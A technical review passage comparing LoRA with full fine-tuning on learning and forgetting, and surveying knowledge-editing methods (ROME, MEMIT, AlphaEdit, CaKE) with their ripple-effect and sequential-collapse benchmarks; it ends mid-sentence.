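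Training runs that produced more intruders also tended to cause more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. Neither model showed a clear relationship between intruders and accuracy on the new task. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the $\sigma_i$ of the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting $\sigma_i$ to 30% of its value undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

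That is good evidence that intruder dimensions do harm, but they can't fully explain forgetting. Full fine-tuning produced almost none of them and still caused more forgetting than LoRA in most of the single-task comparisons.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found the reverse when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one for the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA then lost earlier abilities faster, especially at low ranks. Each merge had added more intruder dimensions to the weights. They see this as a reason to keep a separate adapter for each task, so the choice between an addition and an edit can matter even though a single merge doesn't change the output.

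### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports more favourable results on how well LoRA learns. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using ranks from 1 to 512 and trying a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setup. High-rank LoRA reduced the loss at nearly the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest.

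LoRA can match full fine-tuning only if the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the training data and covers the feed-forward layers. Attention-only adapters did worse than feed-forward-only adapters, even with slightly more parameters (0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones gave no further benefit.

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts at least one at a disadvantage. In some tests, LoRA also worked less well than full fine-tuning with large batches of training examples, and a higher rank didn't help.

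In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts, even rank one was enough. Thinking Machines Lab had predicted this by counting the bits of information that training provides. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit, so the total was at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

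LoRA also takes less computation per training step. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, full fine-tuning needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ for the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back through the layer, and $N^2$ for the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for its own two matrices:

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, this comes to 67.4%.

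These experiments measured how well the models learned, not what they forgot, so they don't contradict the findings about intruder dimensions.

### How much an adapter can store

The condition about capacity depends on how much an adapter of a given rank can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. No model can predict such text without having seen it, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404.

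The main tests used a language model with only 2.2 million parameters so that training could continue until storage nearly stopped growing.

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
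| LoRA on feed-forward layers only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| All weights | 2,200,000 | 3.95 |

Rank-one adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and that figure was still rising when training stopped. At 2 to 3.4 bits each, the 131,072 adapter parameters in the earlier rank-16 example would store roughly 33 to 56 kilobytes.

Feed-forward layers have an advantage on random text too, even though it contains no facts or grammar. Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter changes the hidden state at a position directly, while an attention adapter changes it through averages over earlier positions.

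They also found that the frozen model can limit how much an adapter stores by keeping the logits small. With a randomly initialised base model, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The largest logit this model could produce was about 3.8, which gives a token a probability of only about 2% when the other 2,047 logits are near zero, however well the adapter has learned the answer. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the logits raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter. So an adapter can memorise text without useful features from pretraining, as long as the logits can get large enough to make a token probable.

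Thinking Machines Lab's bit count is consistent with results from Tan and colleagues, who planted two-digit secrets in the training data for an ordinary task. An adapter trained directly on the answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets in its own attempts and so got little or no reward for them.

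In Tan and colleagues' table, storage per parameter rises with rank. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (November 24, 2026) reports that it falls. The paper proposes choosing a rank by calculating how many bits the unmodified model would need to encode a dataset, then picking an adapter that can hold that many. In one example, a rank-6 adapter on feed-forward layers stored 6.67 of a dataset's 6.75 kilobytes. Engram reports that its predictions also work on real datasets.

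The company sells customised models, so it has a commercial interest in adapters being predictable. It is developing agents for workspaces in Notion, a note-taking application, and legal models with the company Harvey, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Its chief executive is Dan Biderman, the first author of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found, like Engram, that higher ranks stored more in total but lower ranks could store more per parameter. The disagreement with Tan and colleagues may come from the data. They used more random text than an adapter could hold, whereas a large adapter trained on a small dataset has unused capacity, which lowers the average amount stored per parameter. Model size could also matter, since their trend with rank comes from a tiny model. All three studies agree that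 a higher rank gives more total capacity, which is enough to justify a larger adapter for a larger dataset, but a formula for the exact rank needs more independent testing.

### Does LoRA forget less?

The 2024 comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning tested each method only at the learning rate that gave it the best score on the new task. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, so LoRA's apparent advantage could just mean that the two methods were compared at different points on the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) set out to fix this weakness.

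Liu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates, saved checkpoints, and plotted learning against forgetting. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern in mathematics. Higher LoRA ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. These results depended on using the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining, since full fine-tuning with a different optimizer caused more forgetting. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the 2024 result.

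Other experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results, and most are weaker evidence about the trade-off because they compare fewer settings. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, the reverse of what Shuttleworth and colleagues found with RoBERTa. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it must have learned less to begin with.

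*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) comes closer to a fair test, because the model learned about as much with either method. On a set of medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with LoRA got 193 right that it had got wrong before, and 286 wrong that it had got right. With full fine-tuning, those counts were 191 and 264. On three other question sets, the number of questions the model newly got wrong differed by at most 12 between the two methods. However, the adapters covered only the attention matrices, and Thinking Machines Lab and Tan and colleagues found that to be a poor choice.

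*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on Brazil's official clinical guidelines and found that LoRA learned less about them than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on unrelated tests by 1.9 points with a smaller training set and 4.7 points with a larger one. LoRA lowered it further, with the largest gap on a test of following instructions. The paper suggests intruder dimensions as the reason LoRA did worse.

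LoRA compares well with other methods that train few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six of them in twelve settings, covering mathematics, coding and image generation, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine. In one of the other three, which used a small adapter on Qwen and a high learning rate, it caused the most.

These results don't support treating low rank alone as a safeguard. LoRA often causes less forgetting at its usual settings, but full fine-tuning can do the same with a smaller learning rate, and either method can do a lot of damage with a large one.

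### Teaching French to an English model

Signe Talla and colleagues directly compared LoRA with adapters that can't be merged into the model's weights. They taught French to a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on English. With each method, they trained extra parameters equal to 20% of the model's size, all in or beside the feed-forward layers. The training text was 90% French and 10% English.

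They also tested their own gated adapter, called neutral residues. A ReLU gate multiplies the adapter's output, so the adapter can switch off completely on some inputs. An extra loss penalises any adapter output on English text, which should train the adapter to output zero there.

The table shows results at selected learning rates. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Signe Talla and colleagues call it perplexity, but true perplexity can't be below 1. The task scores are averages over several question sets.

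| Method and learning rate | English loss | French loss | English tasks | French tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.663 | 1.175 | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.00005 | 0.705 | 0.840 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.0002 | 0.811 | 0.758 | 38.9 | 43.6 |
| LoRA, 0.00002 | 0.716 | 0.842 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, 0.0002 | 0.745 | 0.802 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Plain adapters, 0.0002 | 0.689 | 0.797 | 46.0 | 42.4 |
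| Gated adapters, 0.0002 | 0.673 | 0.787 | 46.4 | 42.5 |

At the same learning rate, plain adapters did better than LoRA in every column. Signe Talla and colleagues attribute this to capacity, because adapters add new non-linear units to the model and a merged LoRA adds none. Full fine-tuning at the higher rate improved French the most but made English much worse. At the lower rate, it did slightly better than the gentlest LoRA run in every column, as expected from Liu and colleagues' findings.

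The gated adapters preserved English best. Most of the benefit came from the gate, which worked nearly as well without the extra loss. Using the extra loss without a gate hindered the learning of French. Signe Talla and colleagues think that, without a separate gate, the adapter's own weights end up distinguishing the two languages, which leaves less capacity for anything else. When the training text was entirely French, the gated adapters again preserved English best, with an English loss of 0.684, compared with 0.720 for plain adapters, 0.770 for LoRA and 0.874 for full fine-tuning.

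A repeat of the comparison on Google's Gemma-2B used French, Danish, Hungarian and Slovak. Gated adapters had higher average task scores than LoRA in all four experiments, both in English and in the new language. Plain adapters beat LoRA in three, but in the fourth they learned less Slovak and forgot slightly more English. Neither gated nor plain adapters can be merged into the original weights, so a model that uses them stays about 20% larger.

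## What else changes when one fact is changed?

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer to "The capital of Sri Lanka is" from "Colombo" to "Kotte", and the model gives the new answer even when the prompt is reworded. The model may still start giving "Kotte" as the capital of other countries, or it may continue to give "Colombo" as the city where an ambassador posted to Sri Lanka's capital works. Both failures can follow a single edit, long before the damage that builds up over many edits.

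### Mentioning the edited fact

CounterFact tests locality with prompts about neighbouring subjects. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) expected side effects to be more likely just after the text had mentioned the edited fact, so in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* they put that fact before each test prompt. For example, if an edit has made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt states this and then asks for Montesquieu's native language, which should still be French.

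The table shows how often the right answer was more probable than the edit's new answer.

| | GPT-2 XL, prompt alone | GPT-2 XL, edited fact in front | GPT-J, prompt alone | GPT-J, edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also did worse with the extra sentence, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just seen. But ROME and MEMIT declined far more than the unedited models did. On GPT-2 XL, capped fine-tuning went from the worst of the three methods to the best.

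ROME's formula suggests why. The edit acts mainly at the name of the edited subject, and a prompt about Montesquieu doesn't contain Darrieux's name. When the name does appear, the edit acts there at nearly full strength, and attention can carry the result to later positions. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to make a small GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

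### What a check of the top token misses

Mentioning the Louvre also raised the logit of "Vatican", a word related to Rome, much as CaliNet's slots raised "movie" along with "film". CounterFact's score doesn't reflect this because it compares only two tokens. Here is an invented example in which an edit has changed the Louvre's location to Rome and the test prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in".

| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
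|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| France | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rome | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Vatican | 0.01 | 0.35 |

"Paris" is still the most likely token, so the edit passes both a top-token check and CounterFact's test, which checks that "Paris" is more likely than "Rome". But a program that samples from this distribution now picks "Rome" or "Vatican" 55% of the time, up from 5%. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.62 nats.

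Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. On GPT-2 XL, putting the edited fact before the prompt increased the divergence 22-fold for ROME and 31-fold for MEMIT, but only 1.3-fold for capped fine-tuning.

The reported divergences look too small, at 0.000033 or less. When the edited fact came before the prompt, ROME cut the right answer's average lead over the new one by 0.46. A shift that large implies a divergence of roughly 0.1 nats or more. Perhaps the code averaged the terms for the 50,257 tokens instead of summing them, in which case ROME's true figure would be about 1.7 nats. The ratios between the divergences would be the same either way.

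More recent papers have refined this kind of test. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) uses the KL divergence as a baseline and adds an easier-to-read score, the share of the *k* most probable tokens that stay the same after the edit. In the Eiffel Tower example, the top two tokens change from "Paris" and "France" to "Paris" and "Vatican", so the score is 50%.

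An edit should produce a large divergence on the edited prompt, so the full KL divergence can't separate the intended change from unintended ones. *KLOD* (2026) removes the target token from both distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computes the divergence between the rescaled distributions. In the earlier three-token example, this divergence is zero because raising the logit for "Kotte" didn't change the ratio between the probabilities of "Colombo" and "Kandy".

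Ordinary training on a new fact can also make the model bring up that fact where it doesn't belong. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls this effect "priming" and studies it with 1,320 texts. The probability a model gave to a text's key words before training predicted the amount of priming afterward. Adding intermediate "stepping-stone" text or pruning the weight updates reduced priming by 50–95%, and the model still learned the new information.

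*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used about 353,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how side effects fade as topics get further from the one being forgotten. It tested eight methods for making Llama-3-8B forget hazardous biology. Accuracy fell more on closely related topics than on distant ones. Each method had its own pattern, which was nearly identical on three other models, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model. This is only indirect evidence about edits, because forgetting a whole field is a much bigger change than correcting one fact.

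### RippleEdits: facts connected to the edited one

Some connected facts should change after an edit and others should not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces the RippleEdits benchmark to test both. Its example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
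|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Now Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
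| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the editing methods' average scores were between 38% and 66%. The methods did well on the alias tests but worse on the others. The table gives averages for GPT-2 XL.

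| GPT-2 XL | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The last column is the most worrying. The model knew these facts before the edits, and the edits did not imply any change to them, so an edit without side effects would score 100%. ROME probably alters them because its key represents the subject and not the relation. A question about Prince's mother produces nearly the same key at his name as a question about his siblings, so it gets nearly the whole change. ROME's KL penalty only limits changes to the continuation of "Prince is a".

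Newer models do somewhat better, but the problem remains. Park and Jo tested 100 edits of well-known subjects on RippleEdits. Relation specificity on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 ranged from 41% to 65%. They warn against close comparisons because the number of edits that passed the initial check varied from 18 to 99 across their experiments.

A model can also get more of an edit's consequences wrong when the subject is well known. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. They suggest this is because a popular subject has more facts that depend on the edited one.

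Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA-7B. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them, produced a response like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. GPT-3, which they tested only this way, averaged between 78% and 90% on the benchmark's three sets of facts, but scored below 34% for logical generalisation on two of them. It declined to answer about half of a sample of the logical generalisation questions, which the benchmark counts as a failure. The benchmark may be too strict here, because declining to name further relatives seems reasonable when the prompt gives a false premise about someone's family.

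### MQuAKE: questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that chain two to four facts together. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Most of the benchmark uses invented facts, with one to four edits per question, and a smaller part uses real changes between 2021 and 2023. It includes only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. Each question was asked in three wordings and counted as correct if at least one of the three answers was right.

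The table shows GPT-J's results on the invented facts. Zhong and colleagues scored the unedited model on the old answers and the edited models on the new answers. For the last column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
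| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT, the model recalled nearly every new fact but could use few of them in multi-step reasoning. Writing out the steps helped because it made each one a direct question, the kind the edit was made for, but it recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores the edits as text without changing the weights. It prompts the model to split the question into smaller ones and give a tentative answer to each. It then retrieves the most relevant stored fact and asks the model whether that fact contradicts its answer. With MeLLo, GPT-J got 38.9% of the chained questions right, close to its score before any edits. But when the store held the edits for 3,000 questions, the score dropped to 14.2%.

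### Why a new fact doesn't reach the next step

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the MQuAKE test on newer models and looked inside them for the cause. Chained questions are difficult even for unedited models. To complete "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", a model first has to identify "France" in its early layers. It then moves that information to the end of the prompt in its middle layers and finds the currency in its later ones. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "France" at the end of the prompt with that of "China", the answer usually changed to China's currency. Such replacements worked 85% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B.

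This order causes problems for edits made in a single place. In the Sri Lankan example, the prompt "The capital of the country where Kandy is located is" doesn't name Sri Lanka, and the model may identify the country only after the early layer that ROME has changed. It then retrieves the capital from later layers that still favour "Colombo". WISE has the opposite weakness because it acts in a late layer. When the prompt is about the mayor of Sri Lanka's capital, the model may already have retrieved "Colombo" before that layer. In the experiments, ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first.

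The proposed remedy, CaKE, trains a LoRA adapter on small puzzles that require the new fact to solve. For an edit that changes someone's citizenship to Japanese, the model might be told that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asked which page mentions that person's country of citizenship.

| Chained questions answered correctly | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | 27.0% | 40.7% |
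| ROME | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| WISE | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| LoRA trained on the plain fact | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| LoRA trained on puzzles (CaKE) | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| MeLLo | 16.1% | 7.8% |

The puzzles more than doubled LoRA's score on both models, and Llama-3-8B's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. MeLLo did much worse here than in the 2023 experiments, so keeping facts as text doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. MeLLo has to retrieve the right fact, and the model has to follow MeLLo's long instructions.

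### What should the new probabilities be?

Edits often don't have definite consequences, although these benchmarks assume that they do. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and no dataset can establish what probability a model should now give to "American".

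To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which one fact about a person makes others more or less likely. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupation. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about this world, using names and facts from the database Wikidata, and trained a small transformer on it from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus by counting how often each statement appeared. The Bayesian model treats an edit as new evidence, strong enough to raise the new answer to a probability of at least 95%. It then works out the probability of each occupation $d$ by averaging over every place $u$ where the person might have studied:

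$$p(d) = \sum_u p(d \mid u)\, p(u)$$

Suppose that 70% of school A's graduates are architects but only 20% of school B's are, and that, based on the evidence, someone has an 80% probability of having graduated from A and a 20% probability of having graduated from B. The probability that this person is an architect is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$. An edit that raises the probability that they graduated from B to 95% should lower the probability that they are an architect to $0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.225$. If the edited model names school B but still gives "architect" a probability of 0.60, that probability is too high by 0.375.

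Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by training a rank-one LoRA adapter only on the new answer. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most probable answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation. The error is the average distance between the transformer's probability and the Bayesian one.

| | Accuracy, before → after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
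| The edited fact | 90% → 100% | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| The dependent fact | 97% → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| The same kind of fact about someone else | 91% → 90% | 0.21 → 0.20 |

The edit had almost no effect on the dependent fact, the occupation. The score fell from 97% to 1% because the right answer changed in every one of these cases, so a model that kept all its old answers about occupations would also score about zero.

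Editing also made the transformer less consistent with itself. After an edit, it gave the new answer a high probability, but its probability that the resulting statement "is true" didn't rise to match. The average gap between the two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52 across all edits.

The transformer had only 83 million parameters, and its probabilities were far from the Bayesian model's even before editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their standard also requires specifying in the Bayesian model which facts depend on which, and nobody could do that completely for the real world.

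### Do added parameters have the same problem?

The result in the artificial world counts against added parameters as much as against weight edits. The model produces the same output whether Hase and colleagues' LoRA adapter is kept separate or merged into the weights. Training an added slot on the same single answer would provide no more information about occupations than training the adapter did, and the training loss is already low once the model outputs the new school.

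Yao and colleagues' 2023 comparison shows that where the change happens makes a difference. They tested several methods on GPT-J, one edit at a time. One of these, IKE, puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt.

| GPT-J | ROME | Transformer-Patcher | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer under another name for the subject | 37% | 97% | 18% | 89% |
| Reversed question | 46% | 34% | 1% | 93% |
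| One further step of inference | 51% | 3% | 6% | 55% |
| Other facts about the subject unchanged | 79% | 92% | 99.5% | 84% |
| Unrelated answer unchanged after the edited fact | 50% | 18% | 39% | 66% |

Transformer-Patcher adds its slot in the last layer, so it can raise the logit of the new answer, but no later layer can use the change to infer related facts. ROME edits an earlier layer, which leaves later layers to use the change. SERAC's strict gate leaves other facts about the subject almost entirely unchanged, but it also keeps the edit from reaching most questions that depend on the edited fact. Transformer-Patcher freezes the original weights, but this didn't prevent loud facts, which are edited facts that affect the model's response to unrelated prompts. It did worse than ROME when the edited fact came before an unrelated prompt.

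ROME's 37% for alternative names conflicts with the results in RippleEdits, where every method scored at least 87% on such names. RippleEdits left out questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, so it probably excluded names that the model didn't already connect with the subject.

The training data matters more than whether the trained parameters are new. CaKE and the plain LoRA baseline both train adapters, but only CaKE's puzzles taught the model to use the new fact in a further step. Larger models may need less help with this. Llama-3-70B answered 53.2% of MQuAKE's chained questions correctly after LoRA training on the plain facts, and 65.4% after CaKE.

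## Why do repeated weight edits damage a model, and what prevents it?

MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one operation, and the model still wrote varied text afterward. But in sequential editing, each edit changes weights that earlier edits have already changed. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested sequential editing with ROME and MEMIT and found that both methods eventually broke the model (*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*).

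### Slow forgetting, then collapse

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one CounterFact statement at a time, never editing the same subject twice. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether earlier edits still held and whether the model could still do four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

With ROME, almost every edit succeeded at first, but scores on neighbouring facts, earlier edits and four language tasks slowly declined. Between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model collapsed. New edits began to fail, nearly all the earlier ones were lost, and the model could no longer do any of the four tasks. MEMIT lasted about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. On GPT-2 XL, it destroyed the model's ability to recognise paraphrases well before the collapse.

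The distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values also grew slowly and then jumped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that once the edited layer has changed too much, the other layers, which were trained alongside the original, can no longer use its output.

With ROME, a single edit could cause the jump. When the researchers made that edit on an untouched model, it still broke the model and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They considered these "disabling edits" a basic limitation of ROME, but a follow-up paper, *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), traced them to an inconsistency in ROME's code. Disabling edits don't explain MEMIT's collapse. The edit that broke the model late in a MEMIT sequence did no such damage when it was made first, so the harm must have built up over many edits.

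### Leaks between overlapping keys

ROME's formula shows that an edit also changes the layer's output for other keys, in proportion to their overlap with the edited one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, add up these leaks over a sequence. After $n$ edits, the output for an unrelated key $k$ has shifted by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, r_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}$$

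where $k_i$ is the key of edit $i$ and $r_i$ is the change that the edit was meant to make. For a fact that someone has edited earlier, the sum covers only the later edits, so the oldest edits suffer most.

The leaks would vanish if all keys were perpendicular after accounting for $C$. But a layer can hold only as many perpendicular keys as each key has dimensions. Hu and colleagues argue that models fit in more facts by using keys that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. They measured the overlaps between keys in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and several generations of Llama. Most were close to zero, but every layer had some much larger ones. Bigger models had less overlap.

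Even tiny overlaps add up over many edits. Suppose every overlap has a size of 0.01 and every edit makes a change of the same length. If the leaks all pointed the same way, 10,000 edits would shift an unrelated fact by 100 times the length of one change. If their directions were random, most would cancel, and the total would grow with the square root of the number of edits. The shift would then be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$ times the length of one change, which is as far as a deliberate edit would move that fact.

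Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. Superposition explains why editing one fact affects others, but not how many edits a model can take before it breaks. Newer methods make far more edits to some of the same models, even though the keys overlap just as much.

### Overconfident answers and growing weights

The damage also depends on the size of each change. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit (a newer method explained below) make larger changes than they need to because they run the gradient-descent search for a target vector too long. Unedited models gave the right answers to CounterFact prompts an average probability of 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. After editing, the new answers had average probabilities of 0.65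 to 0.99. To raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the target vector has to add 4.6 to the log-odds.

Repeated edits also increase the norms of the edited matrices. A matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how large its entries are overall. Over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the norms rose with every update, reaching more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit.

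Since the final hidden state is the sum of all the blocks' outputs, a layer with larger outputs has more influence on the next token. Before the edits, layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total size of these outputs. Afterward, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together supplied 85%. Their larger outputs help the edits succeed by overriding the rest of the model, but they also outweigh information that other tasks need.

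To test these explanations, the researchers changed MEMIT in two ways and called the resulting method ENCORE. They stopped the search for a target vector as soon as the new answer became the most probable token in all the contexts used. They also added a penalty, $\lambda\lVert W' - W_0 \rVert^2$, on the distance between the edited matrix $W'$ and the matrix $W_0$ before the update.

| Llama-3-8B, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
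|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With the penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The penalty helped most, which is good evidence that weight growth causes much of the damage to this model. But weight growth can't explain all the damage in every model. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's overall score after 10,000 edits was already 74.2, and ENCORE raised it only to 74.6.

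The damage an update does depends on which directions in the weight matrix it changes, as well as on its size. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the singular value decomposition to split Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices into directions, the strongest being those with the largest singular values. When they kept only the strongest directions, which made up 5% of the singular values' total, the model retained about 63% of its performance on four language tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions did severe damage, while changes of the same size to the weakest did almost none.

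They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. The strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones, and the model's edits and general abilities collapsed over the same period. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. With it, MEMIT scored 83% on edited ZsRE prompts after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. This suggests that protecting these directions helps and that their rotation partly caused the collapse.

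### AlphaEdit: using directions that old facts leave free

MEMIT accepts some disturbance to old facts in exchange for storing new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead rule out any change that would affect a sample of old facts, and store the new ones as well as they can within that limit. The method has four steps:

1. Run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect their keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$.
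2. Split $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction.
3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. These approximate the null space, the set of directions that the sampled keys don't use at all. If they form the columns of $U$, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ projects any key onto them.
4. Find the best update of the form $\Delta P$ by minimising

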